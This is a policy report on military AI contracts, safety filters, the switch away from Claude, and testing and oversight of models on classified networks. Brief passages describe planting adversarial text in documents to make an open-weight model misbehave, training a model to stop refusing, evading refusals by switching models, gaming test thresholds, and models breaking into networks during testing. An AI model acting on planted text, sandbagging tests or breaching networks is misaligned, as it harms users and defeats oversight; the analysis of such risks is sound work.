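The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. A military headquarters might consider that request routine, so OpenAI would have to relax some refusals to make the model useful for such work. The blacked-out text on "Mission Models" in the February contract might show how far OpenAI agreed to relax them.

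OpenAI contrasted its approach with that of companies that had weakened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The later court record on Claude Gov gives this some support, since Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts but cannot block them. OpenAI's classifiers would be a stronger safeguard if they can stop a request and report it to the company, but no outsider has confirmed that they can do either on a classified network.

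### Engineers in the commands and a redacted section

OpenAI also promised to place cleared engineers with the government and to keep cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It did not say whether these researchers can stop a use or can only advise on it or help fix the model afterwards.

To work as a check on misuse, cleared staff would also need access to the logs, enough knowledge of an operation to recognize a breach, and permission to report what they found to someone at OpenAI with the authority to act. If the breach involved a Top Secret operation, an engineer could not describe it to most of the company's managers or its board. OpenAI has not published a procedure for such reports or the number of staff involved.

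According to The Intercept, the released contract instead has the engineers help government employees install and use the system, and the department may send them to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. An engineer in a command's headquarters would see much more of how officers use the model than a colleague in San Francisco would. But the engineer would be in an awkward position to object to a commander's plans, because their job is to make the system useful to that commander.

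Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, saw the arrangement as evidence that engineers are working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance and targeting. The contract does not show what they do each day, and an engineer at a command might spend most of the time fixing logins and broken software. Still, their presence weakens any claim that OpenAI only sells a general tool and has no part in how the armed forces use it.

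The same contract has a section headed "System Oversight", which the department redacted in full. Going by the heading, the section could set out OpenAI's right to inspect logs, or it could cover the department's supervision of OpenAI or of its own users. It is the most likely place to find out whether OpenAI can verify compliance with its red lines.

The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI. But it was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, so it is not yet clear whether OpenAI negotiated more oversight.

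### What happens after a breach

OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government violated it. Tillipman doubts this offers much protection, because the violation would already have happened by the time OpenAI acted. She also cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement. The administration might do the same with an OpenAI model.

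How OpenAI could terminate the agreement depends on the type of contract, which the company did not name in February. The Intercept's documents show that the agreement amended OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal, an "other transaction" agreement, so the rules for ending it are largely those the two sides negotiated. OpenAI has not published any of these rules beyond its general statement. If a company withdrew its model over an ambiguous clause, it might also have to defend that decision in court, with much of the evidence classified.

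### Later changes

OpenAI has not amended its published statement since 2 March. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, shows that the prototype agreement's record was last modified on 31 March and that the agreement's end date has moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The record does not show whether any terms on use changed. In May the Department of War named OpenAI as one of eight companies whose models it would use on classified networks for "lawful operational use", but did not explain how that announcement related to the February contract.

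OpenAI (2026) repeated in a June letter to Amnesty International that the agreement includes all three red lines, along with limits on deployment, safety controls and oversight. A spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept much the same in September. The letter and Evans both described the weapons limit as a ban on directing autonomous weapons, without mentioning that the published clause applies only where law or policy requires human control. Either the final contract contains a stronger ban than that clause, or the company is still overstating what the clause prohibits.

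## Several suppliers on Defense Department classified networks, May to December 2026

In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks at IL6 and IL7 for "lawful operational use". The companies are SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department left out Anthropic, which had refused to drop its last two limits on the use of Claude. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) described the department and Anthropic as still at an impasse in late October.

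The announcement partly described plans. The War Department wrote that the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities", and DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight were already authorized to do so. xAI and OpenAI had signed their own deals for classified work in February, and Google had in April. It is unclear whether the May agreements changed the terms of those deals. In June the department was still testing these three companies' models as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

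### What the eight companies supply

Emil Michael told CNBC that the department had signed up "open source" suppliers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. He probably meant "open source" to cover models whose weights can be openly downloaded. He did not say which of these groups the other companies belong to, so the table sorts them by what they sell.

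| Company | Most likely contribution | What else it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models | Open weights of some smaller models |
| SpaceX | Grok models | Open weights of some older Grok versions |
| Google | Gemini models | Its air-gapped cloud, its own AI chips and some open weights |
| Microsoft | Classified cloud regions | OpenAI's models and some of its own |
| Amazon Web Services | Classified cloud regions | OpenAI's models and some of its own |
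| Oracle | Classified cloud regions | Models from other developers |
| Nvidia | Chips and the software that runs them | Open weights of its Nemotron models |
| Reflection | Open weights | Help with installing and retraining them |

The eight agreements therefore give the department fewer than eight independent models. Only three of the companies are included mainly for a leading proprietary model, and OpenAI's model can run in Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Most large models also run on Nvidia's chips, so a shortage of those chips or a serious flaw in their software could affect several suppliers at once.

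The department may add more companies. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals, combatant commanders and investors began calling small defence AI start-ups after the department broke with Anthropic.

### Google's and xAI's terms

Google signed its deal on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It amended an existing contract, probably the 2025 prototype agreement. The amendment includes API access, which lets the department's own software send requests to Gemini without a person typing them into a chat window. Google went ahead despite a letter against the deal signed by close to 600 employees, according to Fortune. A larger protest in 2018 had led the company to give up its work on Project Maven.

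Most of what is known about the wording of Google's contract with the Pentagon comes from The Information, which relied on a person familiar with the matter. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. It also states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google gets no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to terms quoted by 9to5Google.

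Legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* concluded that these limits are not legally binding. Google has given up the right to overrule the department's lawyers if they decide that a use is lawful. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized the deal on similar grounds, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). OpenAI's published limits also depend heavily on what law and department policy already require, so the two companies may differ more in their safety filters than in the uses they permit.

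Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. If a filter blocked analysts from summarizing reports about nerve agents and the department complained, Google would have to help loosen it, but OpenAI could leave it unchanged. It is unclear whether Google could reject a request that it considered dangerous.

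"Settings and filters" most naturally means the software around a model, so Gemini might still refuse requests it was trained to refuse, even with every filter off. Google's business customers can already adjust some of Gemini's filters, so the promise is less unusual than it sounds. But the filters on a military system may cover much more dangerous subjects.

Google can still decline to work on a particular project. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from the drone-swarm contest that OpenAI had joined, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Bloomberg. But the April contract gives Google no clear way to stop the department from using Gemini for similar work.

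Less is known about xAI's terms. On 19 February, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) cited a source who said xAI was the company that had accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. Four days later, a defence official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement for classified systems (Axios, *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026).

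| Model | Permitted use | Who can change the safety filters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | All lawful purposes, with some limits tied to existing rules | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Gemini | Any lawful government purpose | Google, which must help when the government asks |
| Grok | All lawful use | Not disclosed |
| Open weights | Whatever the law and the licence allow | The government |

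### Running open weights

Michael called the department's use of open weights on classified networks a new effort. The department can download and install such weights without help, so it is probably buying engineering support, custom training or early access to new versions from a company like Reflection, but the terms are not public.

Open weights remove the main power Anthropic had over the department, which was to withhold the next version of Claude. If the developer of an open model stops publishing, the department keeps the last release and may retrain it for as long as the licence allows. The old model would still fall behind newer ones unless the department had the people and chips to improve it.

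The department also has to update open-weight models itself. If researchers discover that a certain phrase makes a model ignore its instructions, a company that runs the model as a service can change its filters or supply a corrected version. With open weights, the department has to learn of the discovery, check whether its retrained copy has the same weakness, and fix it. A support contract could assign this work to the developer, whose staff would then need clearances to examine the retrained model.

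Foreign intelligence services can download the same file. They can test it privately for as long as they like and use its internal calculations to search for text that makes it misbehave. They could then plant that text in documents that American analysts are likely to collect. Retraining the model might defeat some attacks, but an attack developed on the original often works on closely related models too. A model with secret weights is harder to study this way, because an attacker without a stolen copy can only send it requests and read the answers.

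The developer of an open model would learn of a breach of its licence only from a leak, a court case or a staff member who worked on the system. The department can also train the model to stop refusing requests, as EdgeRunner AI did with its own model. Only inspectors general, Congress and the department's lawyers would then be left to prevent misuse.

### Moving the work off Claude

The department had given its components 180 days, until 1 September, to replace Claude. It was still using Claude in late April, Axios reported. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent. The department had therefore missed its original deadline, unless it had granted exceptions.

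Michael added that the work on the Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". Maven is Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, and it had Claude built in. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* cites Reuters reporting that Maven used several prompts and workflows made with Claude.

It is hard to tell how much work remained, because Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. A tenth of all requests might come from one busy office, while a tenth of all systems could include dozens of old, hard-to-change programs. On 26 August, BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, a Russian news report, had already given a figure of 90 percent for Anthropic's products and the same end-of-September target. If the two figures measure the same thing, the department made little visible progress in those two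 weeks.

Michael's date was a forecast, so it does not establish that the department finished on time. "Finished" could also mean only that programs had stopped sending requests to Claude, which a program can do in an afternoon, or that someone had also deleted the weights and old conversations, which otherwise stay on the drives.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* in March that installing a different model is the easy part. Most of the work is changing what people have built around the old one. For example, a program might send each incoming report to Claude and ask for the place, date and type of vehicle, and other software might then put the answers on a map.

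Programmers first have to connect the new model, which may need requests in a different format. Then they rewrite the prompts. An instruction that led Claude to write "unknown" when a report had no date might lead another model to guess, and the map would show the guess as a fact. The programmers look for such problems by running old reports with known answers through the new model and comparing the results.

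Claude's replacement could have the same error rate as Claude but make different mistakes. If each model got 30 out of 1,000 reports wrong, and only 10 of those reports were the same, 20 of the new model's mistakes would be ones Claude did not make. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worries about the early period after the switch, when people will still be checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones.

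Security officials also have to approve the change, and a new supplier may need a full review. Kahn called software changes in the department "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. People with highly customized workflows have the most to rebuild and relearn.

Claude's limited role probably made the move easier. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and said it was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. A person who reads each answer can catch some of a new model's mistakes, but replacing an agent that changes files or passes instructions to other software would need much more testing.

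### Whether several suppliers are worth the cost

Michael said that, even apart from the dispute, it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", because any developer may fall behind its competitors. GPT-4o was already available in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud. But the department had built Claude into its daily work, and an authorized alternative was of little use to a program until someone had tested its prompts on the new model. In February a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

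Kahn, who called the May agreements "long overdue", also says that having several models could help against automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to a machine. Users who can put the same question to two models will notice that the answers differ, and may learn to trust each a little less.

Competition also strengthens the department's position in negotiations. One official acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone of talks with the other three developers. A company that insists on strict limits now knows that the department has other suppliers and is prepared to use them. This helps officials who think suppliers should have no say over lawful missions, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who hoped company limits would make up for gaps in the law.

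Each additional model adds work. A hypothetical headquarters with 50 workflows and one model that changes every three months would need 200 rounds of testing a year. With four such models, it would need 800 if it wanted to be able to run any workflow on any model. The department's 30-day target for installing new versions leaves little time for each round. Each proprietary model also adds another set of valuable weights to guard, more chips to reserve in the classified region and more company staff who need clearances.

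Offering several models can also weaken their safeguards, because a user whose request one model refuses can send it to another. The most permissive model therefore largely determines what users can get. In the tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, Grok 4 refused 45.1 percent of the veterans' questions, and the public version of GPT-5.2 refused more than twice as many. Someone with access to both would have been refused by both on at most 45.1 percent of the questions. The classified versions may behave differently, but OpenAI's control over its own safety stack will provide less protection if users can choose Grok from the same menu.

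The department has a strong case for keeping at least two models ready for any work that must not be interrupted. Its case for eight suppliers is weaker, unless it tests the alternatives regularly. It could get most of the benefit by choosing two or three models for each important workflow and using the others for less critical jobs.

### What users report

Public accounts of classified use come mainly from officials rather than users. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no measurements, and he had led the department's side of the dispute. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the department was removing Claude and had little reason to install its latest version. Scientific American cites a Bloomberg report that some defence personnel had earlier preferred Claude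 Gov. Michael's remarks are still useful evidence that OpenAI's and xAI's models were in use on Maven by September, not just under contract.

More is known about GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. The department said in May that over 1.3 million people had used it in five months and written tens of millions of prompts. If that means 20 to 90 million, the average user wrote about 15 to 70 prompts, or roughly one to three a week. Some people probably use it all day, and many must have tried it only once or twice.

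The department also counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, and its staff were teaching sailors to build them in July. But the official who worked faster with Claude at home said they could not build agents on GenAI.mil. The official may have meant agents that work inside other programs, such as an email inbox, because GenAI.mil had no API access. Google's contract provides for API access on classified networks.

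Another official, also speaking about GenAI.mil, was more enthusiastic and had banned staff from bringing in work they had not run through AI at least once, to force them to learn a new skill. Kahn thinks users also need training in the models' limitations and in resisting automation bias, and requiring everyone to use AI does not teach them when to ignore it.

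## Testing and outside oversight of models on classified networks

Officials can test a model on a classified network for three things. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. A mission trial measures how well it does a military or intelligence job. In a security test, testers look for ways to break into the installed system or get at its data. A good result on one test is little evidence about the others. For example, a model that cannot provide useful help with nuclear weapons may still misread a shipping report, and an accurate model may run on a badly protected server.

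| Test | Who runs it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, NNSA for nuclear dangers, the NSA for cyberattacks | Ordinary offices for unclassified questions, secure government sites for classified ones |
| Mission trial | The agency that wants to use the model, often with a contractor or cloud company | Best done on the classified network, with real documents |
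| Security test | The cloud company, outside assessors and the agency's security officials | On the installed system |

### Why some evaluations need a classified setting

The White House (2024) divided testing for dangerous capabilities among several agencies in President Joe Biden's October national security memorandum. The Commerce Department was to lead unclassified testing before models were released, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks. The NNSA had the same time to prepare tests for nuclear and radiological dangers, using Restricted Data where necessary.

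NNSA's task included building automatic tests, a way for experts to question a model directly, and the technical and legal means to move companies' models into its facilities quickly. It had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model at the right classification level. Plans for chemical and biological dangers were less advanced. Agencies had to draw up a roadmap for classified tests, including safeguards so that nobody would mistake them for work on offensive weapons.

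Grading a model's answers often requires classified knowledge. Suppose a tester asks a model to solve a design problem for a nuclear device, and the model proposes three solutions. A physicist without a clearance can tell which ones sound plausible, but knowing which would work may require access to Restricted Data. The graded answers are then more dangerous than the model's output alone, because they show which solution is right. The questions also need protection, since a list of them shows what weapon designers find difficult.

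The memorandum also required the Energy Department to recommend any action needed after a test to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data, which a commercial model might produce by combining published facts.

### What the two sides have to agree first

A developer and a testing agency have to agree on who will hold the model's weights. For an unclassified test, the agency can send its questions to the developer's servers over the internet. It cannot do that with classified questions, so either the developer gives the agency a copy of the weights or both sides use a copy in a classified cloud region. The testers might be able to use a copy that an agency already has for intelligence work, but permission to use a model does not necessarily include permission to retrain it for a test.

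Under the 2024 memorandum, NNSA was to test models both largely as delivered and, where appropriate, after changes that might make them more capable. Testing retrained models matters because a thief or a hostile government could also retrain them.

The two sides also have to decide which safeguards to switch off. Developers often give the Commerce Department's testers models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets testers measure the model's underlying capabilities, rather than only what an ordinary user could get from it with the safeguards on. For example, a hypothetical model might give useful answers to 60 of 100 dangerous questions without safeguards and to 2 with them. A government variant trained to refuse less could fall anywhere between those figures, so officials would have to test it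 separately.

The public record is less clear about who owns the results. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provided for terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and use when developers lend models to the government, but left the wording to be negotiated. A developer might want to stop officials from using a borrowed model for operations or sharing its test scores with people choosing between suppliers. The government might want to keep the results after returning the model.

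The developer needs some of the results to fix the model. If NNSA says only that a model failed, the engineers will not know what to change, but explaining which answer was dangerous and why may reveal a nuclear secret. NNSA can either brief only cleared employees or name a broad subject that the model should refuse to discuss. Naming a subject protects the secret but also blocks many harmless questions.

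### Mission trials and security tests

The 2024 memorandum excluded mission trials from the Commerce Department's responsibilities, so an agency considering a model for national security work had to do its own evaluation. That makes sense, because an outside tester may not know what a good intelligence summary looks like or have the clearance to read one. But it also means that the office evaluating a model is often the one that wants to use it.

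A model's accuracy can vary greatly with the conditions in which it is used. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites reports that in 2024 Maven's image-recognition software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. A language model could have a similar weakness with badly scanned documents or an unfamiliar dialect, which a trial that used only clean English reports would miss.

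Small trials can also miss rare mistakes. A model that gets 1 percent of reports wrong has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 test reports without an error (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). If it processes 10,000 reports a day, it will make about 100 mistakes a day. To confirm a lower error rate, an agency has to test many more reports, and people have to work out the right answer to each one.

The Defense Department's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees much of the testing of autonomous weapons and other major systems. The department has halved the office's staff, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours stricter limits on military AI. Programmes can still run their own trials, but fewer outsiders will be available to check them.

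Security tests are the most established of the three because an authorization to operate depends on them. They can find serious faults that suppliers have left in their products. In 2025 the Army warned that a battlefield communications system made by Palantir and the military drone maker Anduril was a "black box" in which it could not tell whether unauthorized users were reaching applications and data. The Brennan Center reports that the Army has apparently reduced the problem.

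### Which rules reach a model already in use

Attention in Washington has gone mostly to testing models before release, and fewer rules apply once a model is running on a classified network.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover a model already running there? |
|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum and framework, October 2024 | Rescinded in June 2026 | It did, with the strictest requirements for high-impact uses |
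| Defence authorization act for 2026 | In force | Yes, for the Defense Department's major AI systems and for intelligence agencies |
| Commerce Department testing agreements | Voluntary | They allow tests of the model after release, but do not regulate its use by an agency |
| Executive order on early access, 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Its testing provisions are mainly for models that developers have not yet released |
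| National security memorandum, 5 June 2026 | In force | Yes, though most of the detail was left to later rules |

### The 2024 framework and its repeal

The White House issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) as a companion to the 2024 memorandum. The framework covered new and existing AI used as part of a national security system, so it applied to the models in Microsoft's and Amazon's classified clouds.

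The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It allowed them to use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and under the oversight of trained staff.

A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which were allowed with precautions. It included labelling someone a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty, and using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis. From April 2025, an agency had to assess the risks of such a use, test the system in realistic conditions, keep monitoring it and train its operators. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

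Much everyday use of a language model would not have required these precautions. An analyst who asks for a summary of a Secret report and checks it against the original is probably not using the model in a high-impact way. If an agency let the model write and distribute finished reports on its own, the precautions would apply, and the agency would also have to warn readers that the reports came only from AI. Two offices could therefore use the same model on the same network under very different requirements.

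The framework also left agencies considerable freedom. Agencies had to get an independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable", and the reviewer could be one of their own officials who had not worked on the system. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a precaution for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the precaution would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies had to publish the number of waivers each year but not the reasons for them.

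These rules are no longer binding in themselves. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The framework is plainly part of that guidance. Agencies may have copied parts of the framework into their own policies, which would stay in force until rewritten, but Trump ordered agencies to update such policies. The Constitution, surveillance statutes and the laws of war still apply.

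Trump's memorandum requires AI used in national security work to be reliable and controllable, comply with the law, and respect civil liberties. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for ensuring this. The memorandum has no equivalent of the 2024 lists of banned and high-impact uses. A new governance policy and a classified annex were due by 3 September, along with an update to the autonomous weapons directive cited in OpenAI's contract. Standard testing methods from the NSA and the director of national intelligence were due a month later.

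The Electronic Privacy Information Center criticized the change in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that the new text gives "lip service" to constitutional rights. The administration holds that the earlier rules slowed the adoption of AI and left agencies dependent on single suppliers. Whether the new approach is weaker in practice depends largely on the governance policy and the annex. Readers without a clearance will not be able to judge the annex.

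One provision of the new policy could reduce developers' role in oversight. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from losing a tool during an operation. But tightening a filter after discovering misuse might also count as a material change, so a developer might need government approval to do it. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safeguards, and it is unclear how that fits with the policy.

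### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The government's main AI testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, within NIST. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements support testing in classified environments and allow the centre to assess models after release. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The energy and defence agencies therefore do not need separate arrangements for every test, and their experts can bring knowledge that the centre's staff lack.

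The results are still only partly relevant to a classified installation. If the centre tests the same weights that an agency uses, it can assess the model's knowledge and how easily someone could make it misbehave. The centre would not learn what instructions the agency gives the model, which databases the model can search, or what officials do with the answers. If the agency uses a government variant of the model, even the evidence about refusals may not apply.

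The centre is also small, with about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to CNN. Some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA instead. Others objected that only the centre had suitable staff and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. An NSA test could draw on more classified information, but fewer people at the developer could see the results.

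In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House may want closer coordination, but it has also backed rapid adoption of these models, so testers who answer to it may find it harder to report unfavourable results.

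The centre has no power to keep a model off a network. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither federal agencies nor developers are legally obliged to act on the centre's findings. The centre's technical staff are well regarded, so an official might take a warning seriously, but could also ignore it.

### What Congress has required

The defence authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains the clearest requirement to examine systems already in use. It requires the Defense Department to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a department-wide method for assessing AI models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The team must assess major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress, and it ends by 2030 (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025)).

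The department's chief digital and AI officer leads the team, which gives it access and technical knowledge but means the department is assessing itself. The timetable is also slow. GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's classified clouds in January 2026, and officials may have replaced it several times by 2028. The assessments will be more useful if the team tests each important new version, not just whatever is running near the deadline.

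Another section of the act required a cybersecurity policy for the department's AI within 180 days (by mid-June 2026). AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) also lists a report on threats and protective measures, due on 31 August.

The act covers the intelligence agencies separately. According to Lawfare, they must track the effectiveness, safety and lawfulness of the AI they buy or build, and create risk-based testing standards for common uses. WilmerHale adds that they must evaluate the use of commercial AI tools in classified environments. This requirement comes closest to a legal duty to check how a model such as GPT-5.2 performs in a Top Secret cloud, though an agency can meet it without publishing the results.

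A draft from the House Armed Services Committee for the following year's act proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department, and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The reporting programme would fill a gap. If a model at one headquarters began inventing sources, others using the same version could be warned before they ran into the same problem.

### The June 2026 order on early access

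The executive order of 2 June set up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

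The tests are about cyberattacks, so a model could help with a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold. The order also does not require an agency to stop using a covered model or to retest an old one. Its separate instructions on defending military and national security networks do apply to the systems that run models.

Early access could still help an agency that plans to install the model later. A month may be enough to discover that a new version is much better at finding security flaws, and administrators could then limit its access before connecting it to a classified network. But a month is a short time for a mission trial, especially if the weights have to cross an air gap first.

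The administration finished its framework for this testing by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

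### Who can check how an agency uses a model

Inspectors general are the outside overseers best placed to examine how models are actually used. They work within a department but independently of the offices they investigate, and their cleared staff can inspect classified records and interview users. The Energy Department's inspector general, for instance, reported in 2009 on NNSA's management of its classified network project. An inspector could use the same powers to check a sample of language model prompts against the rules on surveillance. The defense secretary can block some investigations to protect intelligence or military operations, though Congress must then be told.

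Congressional committees can demand briefings, hold secret hearings and withhold money. The 2026 act gives them more access to the legal reasoning behind autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare. Committees do not normally see individual prompts, and they depend on officials to describe a system accurately. After Trump signed the June memorandum, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI left Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. One senator can draw attention to a problem but cannot compel witnesses to appear without a committee's support.

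Toh and Ayoub (2026), of the Brennan Center, argue in *The Business of Military AI* that Congress often does not receive even basic facts about which AI systems the military uses and how well they work. Their report describes the military's lists of its AI systems as secret, and a committee cannot ask for a system's test results if it does not know the system exists.

Lawsuits can bring out facts that neither side had volunteered, as when Anthropic's suit in California revealed that Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts but cannot block them. That fact came out because the company had a contract to defend and a reason to explain its technology. But an American whose location data a model had searched would probably never find out, and so would have no case to bring. The 2024 framework and both of Trump's June documents say that they create no rights anyone can enforce against the government.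 A judge could still enforce the Constitution or a statute, but not the promises in those documents alone.

A developer's cleared staff may notice things that a judge or senator would miss, because they understand the model and may work near its users. The contract determines what they can see. OpenAI's cleared researchers advise on safety at Los Alamos. The oversight section of OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department is blacked out. The department held it against Anthropic that an executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which may discourage other companies from asking.

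Journalists can compare official statements with documents and with what people tell them privately. The contracts The Intercept obtained showed what officials wanted to buy but did not record what anyone had asked the models to do. Vox's reporter got into Los Alamos but could not question o3 himself.

### Secrecy and companies judging their own products

There are good reasons to keep parts of this testing secret. Publishing the nuclear test questions could help someone build a weapon. If developers knew the exact cyber threshold, they could train a model to score just below it without making the model safer. A list of successful attacks on a model would help foreign spies until someone fixed the faults, which can take a long time on an isolated network. Usage records can also reveal which people or countries an agency is watching.

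These reasons do not cover everything the government has withheld. It could publish an unclassified framework without its secret thresholds. It could also disclose which version of a model it tested, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the developer fixed any serious problem, without describing the test questions. Three of the companies the framework concerns saw a draft, so the secrecy has kept the rules from the public more than from the industry.

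Critics worry that the industry plays too large a role in judging its own products. Heidy Khlaaf, who had already objected to the companies' contractual risk forecasts, pointed to disclosures that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. She questioned whether such companies were fit to help build the guardrails. In remarks reproduced by the AI Now Institute, she called letting them decide on life-and-death risks a "subversion of democratic processes". Toh and Ayoub similarly argue that technology companies have gained influence over the testing and oversight of systems they profit from. They also doubt that the department always has enough access to companies' secret technology to check it properly.

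The criticism applies more to the risk forecasts than to the testing as a whole. NNSA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's centre do not sell models, and their evaluations can contradict a company's claims. These testers still depend on the company for early access, a version without safeguards and often an explanation of how the model works. A company can legally decline to take part, so testers have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

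On a classified network, the customer's interests may be just as much of a problem. An office that has promised its commander a faster way to read reports will not be eager to find that the model makes too many mistakes. An independent team with clearances could repeat part of the office's trial without publishing any secret reports. The team would choose the documents itself and mark the answers without knowing whether they came from the model or an analyst.
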